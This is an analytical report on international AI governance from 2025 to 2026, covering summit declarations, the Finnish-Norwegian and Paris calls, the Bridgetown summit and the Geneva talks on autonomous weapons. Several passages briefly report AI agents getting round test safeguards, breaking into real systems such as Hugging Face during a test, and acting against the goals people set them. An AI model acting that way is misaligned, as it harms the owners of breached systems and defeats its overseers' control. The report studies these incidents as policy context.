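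Vance asked for "international regulatory regimes" that encourage AI rather than strangle it, and added that concerns about safety do not all "go out the window". Near the end of his speech, he compared AI to the Marquis de Lafayette's sword, a weapon he said was dangerous in the wrong hands but useful for liberty in the right ones. If AI is like that, the sensible policy is to keep it away from adversaries, and he promised to protect American chips and models from theft. A government that takes this view has little interest in a ban that binds both it and its adversaries, at least for the kinds of AI it thinks it can control.

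Brundage, an AI policy researcher, wrote in *Emergency blog post* that several of these themes were roughly what people had expected. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, welcomed the speech as a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a matter of safety.

### Britain's refusal

Britain's official objection, by contrast, was that the declaration did too little. A government spokesperson told the BBC that ministers "agreed with much" of it but thought it lacked "practical clarity" about global governance and avoided the harder problems AI poses for national security. Ministers gave much the same answer for months, including Vallance (2025) to the House of Lords in February, in *Artificial Intelligence*, and Twycross (2025) in a letter to a peer in July. Feryal Clark, the minister responsible for AI, added in a written answer that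 Britain had "worked hard to agree text" that balanced opportunity with security but could not reach agreement on every part (Clark, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*).

The complaint about clarity is easy to believe, since the fourth paragraph promises little beyond "reflection" and dialogue. The complaint about security is also accurate as a description, since the statement never mentions "national security" and uses "secure" only as one adjective in a list. The British government presumably wanted something on cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Days after the summit it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which fits that reading. The exclusion of military AI can't have been the problem, because Britain had left it out of its own declaration at Bletchley.

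Many people thought Britain declined to sign because of the United States. New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025) quotes Faisal Lalani, a research fellow at the Global Center on AI Governance, suggesting that Britain was "likely fearful of losing U.S. engagement" with its AI institutes. A Downing Street spokesman denied this, saying "This isn't about the US" and attributing the decision to the national interest, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*. Britain signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity, so it was not boycotting the event.

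There is some evidence against the official account. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, found it "difficult to pinpoint what exactly in that statement the government disagrees with". Governments routinely sign declarations they consider too vague, and the ministers never said which clause they could not accept. Britain also did not sign the call of September 2026, which dealt with the subject it had found missing from the Paris statement, although that text may have had other faults. The simplest explanation is that ministers did find the statement weak and did not think signing it was worth annoying an ally that was about to reject it.

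### Reactions

Safety campaigners were the most disappointed. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign and, according to CSIS, considered the text extremely vague and unambitious. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity". The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led and more than a hundred people contributed to, had appeared a week earlier. Bengio spent the summit explaining the risks of advanced models at side events. About 100 side events took place over some ten days, several of them on loss of human control, and CSIS describes them as almost a separate summit from the one that investors and companies attended.

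A British fact-checking charity and a trade body disagreed about their government's refusal to sign. Andrew Dudfield of the charity, Full Fact, told the BBC that the government "risks undercutting its hard-won credibility" on trustworthy AI. The trade body, UKAI, cautiously welcomed the refusal because it doubted that environmental promises could be reconciled with the industry's need for energy and wanted to keep working closely with American partners. Neither reason concerned national security. The companies with the most powerful models were mostly silent on the text itself, and none is on the French list of signatories.

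Defenders of the summit point to the range of countries that took part. Laura Kupe, a visiting scholar at New America, a Washington think tank, wrote that 60 countries had endorsed the declaration, including South Africa, India, Brazil and Nigeria. She hoped they would become "key architects" of global AI governance. Kupe had helped run an official side event, so she was not a detached observer, but she has a point. A red line that people in Nairobi or Jakarta had no part in writing would revive the suspicion that "safety" is a way to deny poorer countries access to AI. Kenya, Nigeria, Morocco and India also have a stake in something more practical than a warning, because they are among the nine founders of the public-interest AI platform.

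Others who wanted a broad summit were less satisfied with the result. Lalani agreed that the summit had included developing countries, but he asked for future declarations to address those countries' specific problems and include commitments they had proposed themselves. Nicolás Grossman, who directs an index of responsible AI at the same centre as Lalani, thought the summit had missed the chance to address the inequalities that AI contributes to. By this account, France gave up the agenda on catastrophic risk and achieved little on the agenda it chose instead. That may be harsh, since the platform and the observatories had only just begun.

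### How the statement compares with a red lines agreement

Nobody in Paris proposed a red lines agreement, and the Global Call began only seven months later. The summit statement is far from what such an agreement would need.

| | Paris statement | A red lines agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, with other organisations on the French list; China but not the United States or Britain | The states with leading developers, above all the United States and China, and as many others as possible |
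| Content | Six priorities and three practical steps | A short list of forbidden uses and AI behaviours |
| Wording | Signatories "recognize", "note" and "look forward" | A named actor, a defined act, conditions and evidence of a breach |
| Checking | None | Tests, audits or inspections by a body with a mandate |
| Consequence | None | Penalties in national law, or loss of market access |

The 58 signatures are therefore very weak evidence of support for prohibitions. China, for example, signed a text that required it to change nothing, much as it had at Bletchley, so a negotiator cannot infer from its signature whether it would open a laboratory to inspectors. The two refusals are equally weak evidence of opposition to prohibitions, because neither government was asked to give up any use of AI.

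If Washington refused to sign because it disliked the language on inclusion and the environment, campaigners could take some encouragement, since a list of five or ten bans would contain none of it. Such a list would also give governments less to object to than the statement, which had dozens of phrases they might dislike, on subjects from linguistic diversity to market concentration. But if Washington disliked the idea of countries making rules for AI together, it would find a list with inspectors much worse than a statement without them. Vance's speech is compatible with either reading. Trump's rejection of "globalist regulation" in November 2026 makes the second more likely, at least for an agreement open to every country.

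Britain's stated position helps the campaign for red lines more than the American one does, because a government that wants practical clarity and a serious treatment of security should prefer red lines to the declaration it was offered. But if Britain mainly wanted to stay close to Washington, its objections to the wording matter little, and other American allies may also follow Washington's lead.

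The firmest conclusion to draw from Paris is that work begun at one summit can be lost at the next. The thresholds planned in Seoul disappeared without a vote, and no government had to explain why. The series has no permanent secretariat or standing mandate, so each host decides what the next meeting is about. France wanted investment, and the unfinished work on severe risks depended on whether France chose to continue it. A list of red lines could be lost in the same way unless the negotiators gave it to a permanent body. Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for no more summits and concentrating on the UN's dialogue and scientific panel.

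## Declarations since Paris: New Delhi and the calls of autumn 2026

After Paris, governments that wanted an international agreement on AI could write a text mild enough for every country to sign, including the United States, or a firmer one that only some would sign. India chose the mild text in February 2026, and Finland, Norway and France tried for a firmer one in the autumn.

### The New Delhi declaration

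The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi was the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley and the first in a developing country. Tens of thousands of people attended, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. When the declaration was released on 21 February, 86 countries and two international organisations, one of them the EU, supported it, which is why some reports give a figure of 88. The United States and Britain, which had refused to sign in Paris, endorsed it, as did China.

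The declaration has one short passage on safety. The signatories call secure and trustworthy AI "foundational to building trust and maximising societal and economic benefits" (The Daily Tribune, *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’*), so safety appears mainly as a way to get people to use the technology. They recognise the industry's voluntary measures and take note of a shared collection of testing tools and benchmarks, but they set no threshold and prohibit nothing. The Global Call's organisers had hoped for a first set of red lines. Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* reported that experts criticised the declaration for offering voluntary initiatives instead of concrete pledges.

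Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the New Delhi summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." His government signed the declaration anyway, which helps to explain its refusal in Paris. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reports that Washington's AI action plan, written after the Paris summit, says too many international efforts have promoted "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct, or have come under the influence of Chinese companies. Washington will apparently sign a text alongside China as long as it clearly sets no rules. The declaration's long list of signatories is therefore almost no evidence of support for prohibitions.

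### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN also tries to include everyone, but through permanent bodies instead of a single text. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, governments agreed to set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews existing research for governments, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does, and has no mandate to inspect laboratories. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

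In June the panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", according to a United Nations timeline. The following month it released a preliminary report in Geneva, which Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, describe as evidence of human-rights violations, harm to women and children, and damage to democratic institutions. They work at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which had proposed such a panel to the UN, so they are not neutral about its value. On 21 September the panel added a brief on AI safety and the loss of human control. Guterres encouraged experts from frontier laboratories and AI safety institutes to engage with the panel, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). Governments now learn mostly from the companies whether AI systems are close to crossing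 a given red line, and a panel they trust could help to settle the question.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met for the first time on 6 and 7 July. Guterres told the opening session that the panel would provide the evidence and the Dialogue "must now give the world direction", according to the United Nations. He named safety as the first of four priorities and asked countries to align how they test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility. He later said that 111 of the countries taking part had never joined an international discussion of AI before. Unlike the summit series, the Dialogue has a secretariat, shared by the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's technology envoy, so its agenda should depend less on the host.

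It has not yet produced any rules. In Geneva, Guterres announced a child-safety pledge, a network and a fund to help countries build AI capacity, and an initiative on environmental transparency. Child safety is among the Global Call's ten examples, but the pledge is voluntary, not a ban. Governments agreed on none of the red lines the campaign had hoped for and will not meet again until after the campaign's deadline.

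### The Finnish and Norwegian call

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the UN on 21 September 2026. The text, published in full in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), responds to recent cases of AI systems getting round test safeguards and breaking into real computer systems. The signatories declare that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" and make three requests:

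- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by experts with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

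The request to companies has two weaknesses. Only governments can make testing mandatory, and the leaders don't promise to legislate. Testing before deployment would also have done little to prevent the incident that made the call urgent, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Rules on how companies contain a model under evaluation would have been more relevant.

The proposed institution is the most ambitious idea in any of these texts. Suppose it had set a threshold for hacking ability, and an evaluator found that a new model exceeded it. The evaluator would inform the institution, which would call the member states together. The leaders do not say what the states could then decide, or whether the developer would have to stop work in the meantime. They also do not say who would have to report the result, which matters if the developer's home country has not joined.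 Like the ministers in Seoul, they set no thresholds.

Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison goes further than the text, since the IAEA has inspectors and a body that only "enables" verification might only publish methods. Stubb also prefers an agency on that model within the UN, but he told Politico that he would leave the form open so that nobody rejected the idea just because the UN was involved. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman“* reports the remark and interprets it as a reference to Trump's dislike of the UN.

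#### Who signed

Press reports disagree about the number of countries that signed. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) and DCNews both give 22, but the original list has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. The 20 countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. Either another government had joined by then or she counted Finland twice.

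The list has since grown. Just before the Bridgetown summit in November, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, put the total at 32 states and the Commission, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

The United States and China did not sign. Britain, France, India, Italy, Japan and Poland were also missing at the launch, so only two members of the G7, Canada and Germany, took part. Singapore was the only signatory from East or South Asia. Stubb hopes Washington and Beijing will join because guardrails would serve both their interests. According to InfoCom, the organisers chose not to ask for a pause or even a slowdown, to make joining easier.

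That restraint did not satisfy everyone who wants stronger rules. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin rights group AlgorithmWatch, argues that governments are losing control of the companies, not of the technology, and that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he says the EU and the US government could act at once by enforcing European law and existing laws against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. He is right about the delay, but enforcement by a few governments protects others only if those governments choose to act, and the September call has support in countries such as Kenya and Moldova that host none of the leading laboratories.

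### The Paris Call for AI Security

On 9 November Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 people, in Paris and by video, to agree on a text that governments and companies could both sign. The meeting followed up on talks between political leaders and AI executives at the G7 summit in Évian in June, and it produced the Paris Call for AI Security.

ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) summarises the French presidency's account of each group's commitments. Governments, developers and researchers will set up a common framework for assessing and managing the risks of advanced models, building on the existing international network of institutes that measure and test them. Evaluators will focus on cyberattacks, on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and on loss of control. The signatories will publish non-sensitive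 results in a standard format in a shared public database. They will also strengthen early warnings of serious incidents and consider creating an international mechanism for cooperation.

The governments plan secure channels through which whistleblowers can report risks, and promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders. The developers of advanced models undertook to:

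- inform the public about their systems' capabilities, limitations and known risks;
- let qualified independent experts evaluate those systems;
- establish mechanisms for interrupting their operation;
- strengthen their own internal oversight.

The French presidency says the Paris Call is the first declaration to bring together company commitments to a coordinated international response to these risks. That is true only on a narrow reading, because sixteen companies had already made joint commitments in Seoul. The Paris Call does improve on Seoul in that governments and companies accept duties in the same text, and a shared database in a standard format would let outsiders compare different companies' models.

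But it is weaker on when a developer must hold back a model. In Seoul the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. In Paris they promised to be able to stop a model, but the account of their undertakings lists no circumstances in which they must stop one. A developer that adds an off switch has done part of what the Global Call's "termination" example requires, but it has not promised to hold back a system whose switch fails.

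The off switch would be an improvement for models that run on the developer's own servers. It is hard to see how it would work for models that anyone can download, since the developer cannot reach the copies. Mistral AI, one of the signatories, publishes such models. Nothing in the Paris Call would deal with a lapse like Mistral's missing Seoul framework, because the presidency's communiqué gives neither a timetable nor sanctions, according to Libnanews (2026).

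#### Attending and signing

Macron wrote that he had obtained "commitments from everyone", in the translation given by NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). But *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, a German news-agency report, lists the first signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Besides Macron, the leaders of eight countries took part, and three of those countries, Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, are not on the list. The US is also absent from it, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, attended. The EU had no official representative, and the presidency's list of participants includes no Chinese official.

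Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, praised cooperation on testing but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of the country's AI Security Institute and said he would put AI at the forefront of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Both governments are among the most experienced in testing frontier models. At the launch they preferred to cooperate without signing the text, though either may sign later.

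OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI were among the seven companies taking part, and the French presidency announced that they had signed. Shortly before the Bridgetown summit, Gill put the total at 17 states and 10 AI developers. In his message to the summit, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 "AI leaders". The difference is probably due to one new signature in each group.

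The company signatures are the most useful part of the Paris Call. The United States did not sign, but three American companies did, so some independent evaluation could go ahead without American law requiring it. However, a company can amend its promises more easily than a state can leave a treaty, as Anthropic showed when it dropped its pledge to pause. Macron wants to make agreement to the principles a condition of market access, which would give the signatures some force.

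### Bridgetown

Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, co-hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November. In *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, Gill told Goldberg that the idea for the summit came from concern about models hacking websites and acting against the goals people had given them. He also wanted the discussion to go beyond frontier models, because less advanced systems can do harm wherever people use them without safeguards.

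The hosts had planned no negotiated outcome and left out military AI. The United States was due to send a senior diplomat, and Chinese experts were also expected. The closing text is a political appeal from the hosts without firm funding pledges, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*, and there is no evidence that Washington or Beijing has committed to it. The newspaper adds that Gill and Renata Dwan had noted in an article on AI safety that neither country backed the main earlier safety initiatives. Gill and Dwan presumably meant the calls of September and November, since both countries signed at Bletchley and in New Delhi.

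Guterres asked member states to develop a global framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", backed by independent and credible oversight (Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*). At the close of the summit, he described this more weakly as a call to "begin discussions" on such a framework. It would include common safety measures, coordinated testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of frontier models, according to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*. Governments would also report serious incidents across borders. He wants compatible national systems rather than a single approach for all countries. Gill said that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation.

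Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will inherit the deadline he set. When he spoke, the UN had not yet chosen a successor, but he said he would advise whoever was chosen to make AI a priority.

Mottley came closer to saying what a government might refuse. When asked, she agreed that a laboratory should pay if its AI agent hacked a bank in Barbados and that her government needed an emergency switch. She argued that the right to shut off a system should be a condition of buying it. A small state could try to write that into a contract without waiting for the UN, although a large supplier might decline to sell.

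Much of the summit was about countries that cannot check AI systems. Gill cited figures showing that rich countries have about 500 teams for responding to incidents such as cyberattacks, while low-income countries have six. Vukosi Marivate, a member of the UN's scientific panel, said that models perform worse in many languages, including African and Caribbean Creole languages, and may be less safe in them. Any future red line would face the same problem, because a system that refuses a forbidden request in English may comply in a language in which nobody has tested it. Guterres has proposed a fund to help countries run such tests, with initial pledges of around $3 billion, but the closing text names no donors.

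### Whether any of them contains a red line

None does. The table gives the provision in each text that comes closest, with the signatories and the most important absences.

| Text | Endorsed by | Absent | Closest provision to a red line |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 86 countries and two organisations at its release | None of the leading AI powers | None |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission at first, later 32 and the Commission | United States and China; at the launch also Britain, France, India, Italy, Japan and Poland | States meet when a model crosses a capability threshold, which nobody has yet set |
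| Paris Call for AI Security, November 2026 | Six countries and several companies at first, later 17 or 18 countries and 10 or 11 developers | United States, Britain and Japan at the launch, though all three attended | Developers must be able to interrupt their systems |
| Bridgetown appeal, November 2026 | The hosts, Guterres and Mottley | No known commitment from the United States or China | None |

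The September signatories come closest to an absolute rule when they say that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". But the sentence does not specify who must comply or what is forbidden, so a developer whose agents had just broken into another company's servers could sincerely endorse it, and an examiner could not apply it to a system.

The September call is the closest thing to the joint statement on treaty talks that the campaign's organisers would accept by 31 December. Thirty-two governments back it, but its signatories only want UN members to "explore" an institution. Calling for treaty talks would take one more sentence, which the organisers left out while they tried to attract the United States and China. Guterres asked governments to finish a framework by November 2027, almost eleven months after the campaign's deadline, and it would not be a treaty even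 if they finished it on time.

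## Attempts at a binding treaty: autonomous weapons and the Council of Europe convention

Alongside these declarations, governments have made two serious attempts at legally binding AI rules. Diplomats in Geneva have discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2013, longer than governments have discussed any other AI red line. The Council of Europe finished a treaty on AI in 2024, but the treaty does not ban any use of AI.

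### A forum where one state can say no

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The convention is mostly procedural. Its restrictions on weapons are in five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. A state that joins must accept at least two of them. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons want to add a sixth protocol.

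Once a person switches it on, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without anyone approving each strike. Its operator may not know precisely what it will hit, or when or where, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Such a weapon need not look like a robot or even use AI. Landmines have had a degree of autonomy for decades, while a remotely piloted drone may have none.

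The CCW's 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China and Israel, which is the main reason for negotiating there. The parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block the agenda, the wording of an expert report or the admission of an observer, as well as the final text of a protocol.

A protocol binds only the states that accept it, so a government that opposes one could let others adopt it and remain free to ignore it. The government still has reasons to veto the protocol, because a ban joined by a hundred states would make the weapon harder to sell and awkward to use alongside allies.

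### The talks from 2013 to 2026

In 2013 the parties asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts. More meetings followed, and in 2016 the parties set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By 2018 about two dozen countries, including Austria, Brazil, Mexico and China, wanted a binding ban on the use of lethal autonomous weapons, while a group led by France and Germany preferred a political declaration on human control. Nearly every government in the expert group opposed deploying fully autonomous weapons, but the United States and Russia resisted a ban, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Impede Steps to Ban 'Killer Robots'*.

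China's position was less bold than it looked. The paper it gave the experts that year defined the weapons narrowly, as systems that nobody can stop once they have started and that keep learning by themselves. A ban on those would have covered almost nothing that armies were building.

The experts agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019, among them that humans remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. The principles are not binding. Since then, the parties have changed the group's instructions three times:

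- In 2021 the CCW's Review Conference, which meets every five years, told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures during ten days of talks the following year. Russia and other opponents had just stopped the experts from submitting a report, according to Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*.
- In 2023 the parties asked for "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding what kind of instrument it would be, as their own report recalls (United Nations (2025)).
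- In 2026 they asked the group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028.

The word "instrument" can mean a treaty or a voluntary code, so after five years of redrafting, the parties still have not decided whether the result will be legally binding.

Support for a treaty grew in the meantime. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to move towards negotiations on the group's draft. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* lists France and Germany among them. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states by August 2026. The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026. Burkhalter's *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?* says they had agreed on a definition of the weapons and some basic principles, but Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations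 growing* (2026) called the text "significantly watered down".

In October 163 states voted at the UN General Assembly for a resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. A government gives up very little by casting such a vote, so the 70 states that said they were ready to negotiate are probably a better measure of serious support.

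### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had already proposed that it launch negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, apparently from the same seven countries, had a clear majority early in the week, and a dozen states backed a one-year deadline, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but his account of the drafting is the most detailed.

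Russia halted the conference on its first morning by blocking the agenda. It objected to letting observers, including the EU and civil society groups, take part in the debate. It had used the same tactic at the annual meeting of November 2024, according to *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024). The chair, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, moved the talks into closed informal sessions to get round the veto. Campaigners suspected that Moscow wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

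The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, an idea it had already raised in October. It argues that the existing laws of war are sufficient. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, the United States was also investing in the technology, and the Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command the month before. Israel also opposed binding rules. The French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde describes China's position as a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". That position is easy to maintain while other states block binding rules.

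European states were split. Austria, Belgium and Ireland were among the seven sponsors. France suggested a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol, although both had joined the Brazilian statement a year earlier. According to Stanciuc, two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. Britain's position fits poorly with its complaint that the Paris statement avoided the harder problems of national security.

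Løvold's account shows how the proposal shrank as the majority tried to bring Russia and the United States on board:

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The key parts in square brackets, meaning disputed, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly restate existing law |
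| Friday night | A plain "protocol", then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate" instead of "negotiate", and no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Negotiators announced the deal at 4:30 on the morning of 21 November. The head of the Russian delegation had reportedly insisted that he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the treaty's supporters gave way because they feared leaving with nothing.

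An unnamed diplomat had said on the Friday that only one delegation still actively opposed opening negotiations, according to Exame's *Conferência da ONU sobre 'robôs assassinos' chega à reta final sem consenso* (2026). That makes Russia look more isolated than it was, since a government that dislikes a treaty can stay quiet while another vetoes it.

The dispute over the word "negotiate" was about what a state concedes by agreeing to start talks. Governments negotiate a text that they expect to adopt, whereas "elaborate" can mean drafting a text or merely developing ideas. But "elaborate" does not rule out a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly, on Russia's initiative, set up a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the treaty in 2024. That committee's mandate specified a "convention", however, while the Geneva mandate refers only to an "instrument".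 Giving up the word "protocol" was probably a bigger concession by the treaty's supporters than giving up "negotiate".

### Progress or a lost opportunity

Thöni called the outcome a "significant achievement", because after more than ten years of discussion the CCW had agreed to start work on an international instrument. He said the next two years of talks would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under the laws of war and which they can only regulate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the "possibility to have a legally binding instrument is still open", noting that the experts may recommend making the instrument a binding protocol.

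She also acknowledged that Guterres had wanted a treaty concluded by the end of 2026. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports her regret that arguments over procedure had also prevented the conference from reviewing how states apply existing rules, at a time of rising civilian casualties.

Stop Killer Robots called the deal a "watered-down mandate", and one campaigner called it a "nothing burger", according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said that states had missed an opportunity. Løvold's main complaint is that Russia and the United States keep a veto over any later move to binding rules.

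That complaint is correct, but it would apply equally to the mandate the seven countries wanted. Under the consensus rule, Russia can block a protocol whatever the mandate's wording. With a mandate to negotiate, Russia would have had to break a public commitment in order to block one, and its opponents lost that advantage. In return they got a deadline for a text, which may not count for much. The previous mandate also ended with the 2026 conference, and it produced material for another mandate.

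The delay matters more for these weapons than it might for others. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute expects them to spread because, unlike nuclear weapons, they are easy to buy or even build, including for criminal groups. As more armies come to depend on them, more governments will have a reason to oppose a ban.

### Why "meaningful human control" is hard to define

Even if Russia dropped its objections, negotiators would still have to decide how much human involvement makes a weapon acceptable. Campaigners have asked for "meaningful human control" over every attack since the British group Article 36 introduced the phrase in 2013. Few people oppose the idea, but they disagree about how to apply it. On a strict reading, a person must approve each strike. A looser reading requires only that somebody watches and can call the attack off. The loosest requires only that a commander chooses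 the area, time and type of target beforehand and understands how the weapon will behave. Warships already have guns that shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because no sailor could approve each shot in time, and navies would reject any definition that banned them.

The expert group tried another formula, "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Its supporters included Australia, Brazil, Germany, Britain and the ICRC. Austria and Belgium accepted it but preferred the word "meaningful". Israel, Russia and the United States opposed it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Russia called the term subjective, and the US delegation said it was new and not required by the laws of war.

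The Russian objection has some basis, since two officers could disagree about what is appropriate in a particular context. But the laws of war already prohibit attacks that would cause "excessive" harm to civilians. That word is no more precise, and armies apply it every day with the help of lawyers.

The experts' draft definition is clearer about which systems count as autonomous. Under GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the weapon must be able to "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The definition is difficult to apply to many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Their software takes control for the last 500 metres of the approach, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). This is partly to defeat jamming, which can cut the pilot's radio link near the target.

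Suppose a drone pilot marks a military truck on her screen and hands over to the software for the last 500 metres, which take 18 seconds at 100 kilometres an hour. She identified and selected the target and the drone only engages it, so it is probably not an autonomous weapon under the draft. But suppose the truck passes under some trees, and the software loses it and locks on to the next vehicle of a similar shape, which turns out to be an ambulance. The radio is jammed, so the pilot cannot intervene. The drone has now identified, selected and engaged a target by itself. Whether it was an autonomous weapon therefore depends on a few seconds of its flight.

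A weapon is not unlawful merely because its operator cannot stop an attack, since a gunner cannot recall a shell either. But a shell cannot switch targets in flight. Drafters could require the drone's software to abandon the attack if it loses the marked vehicle, and engineers could test for that. A general treaty would need many such conditions for different weapons, and a software update could make some of them obsolete.

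The ICRC's proposal relies less on defining control. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict, ban those that target people directly, and restrict the rest. The second ban depends on what the weapon aims at, which is easier to establish than whether human control was meaningful, though it is not always clear, since the truck in the example has a driver. The ICRC also supports this ban on principle. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds says that letting an algorithm decide who dies is "not something that you can fix with better technology", so a machine more accurate than soldiers would not change the organisation's view.

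### The blinding-laser ban and the cluster-munition ban

The parties to the CCW have banned a weapon under the same consensus rule before. At the first Review Conference, in Vienna in October 1995, they adopted a protocol that forbids using in war, or transferring, laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. These weapons were not yet in general use. The United States had been developing them and dropped its resistance only shortly before the conference, and a Chinese manufacturer had been offering one for sale.

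The 1995 protocol banning blinding lasers was narrow enough for the military powers to accept. Lasers that measure distance, guide bombs or disable an enemy's optical equipment remain legal, even if they blind somebody incidentally, and the powers could easily do without the weapon they gave up. Autonomy is much harder to give up, because engineers can add it to almost any weapon and armies at war already rely on it. The protocol shows that consensus can produce a ban if the leading developers decide that they do not need the weapon, but in 2026 the United States and Russia had decided that they needed autonomy.

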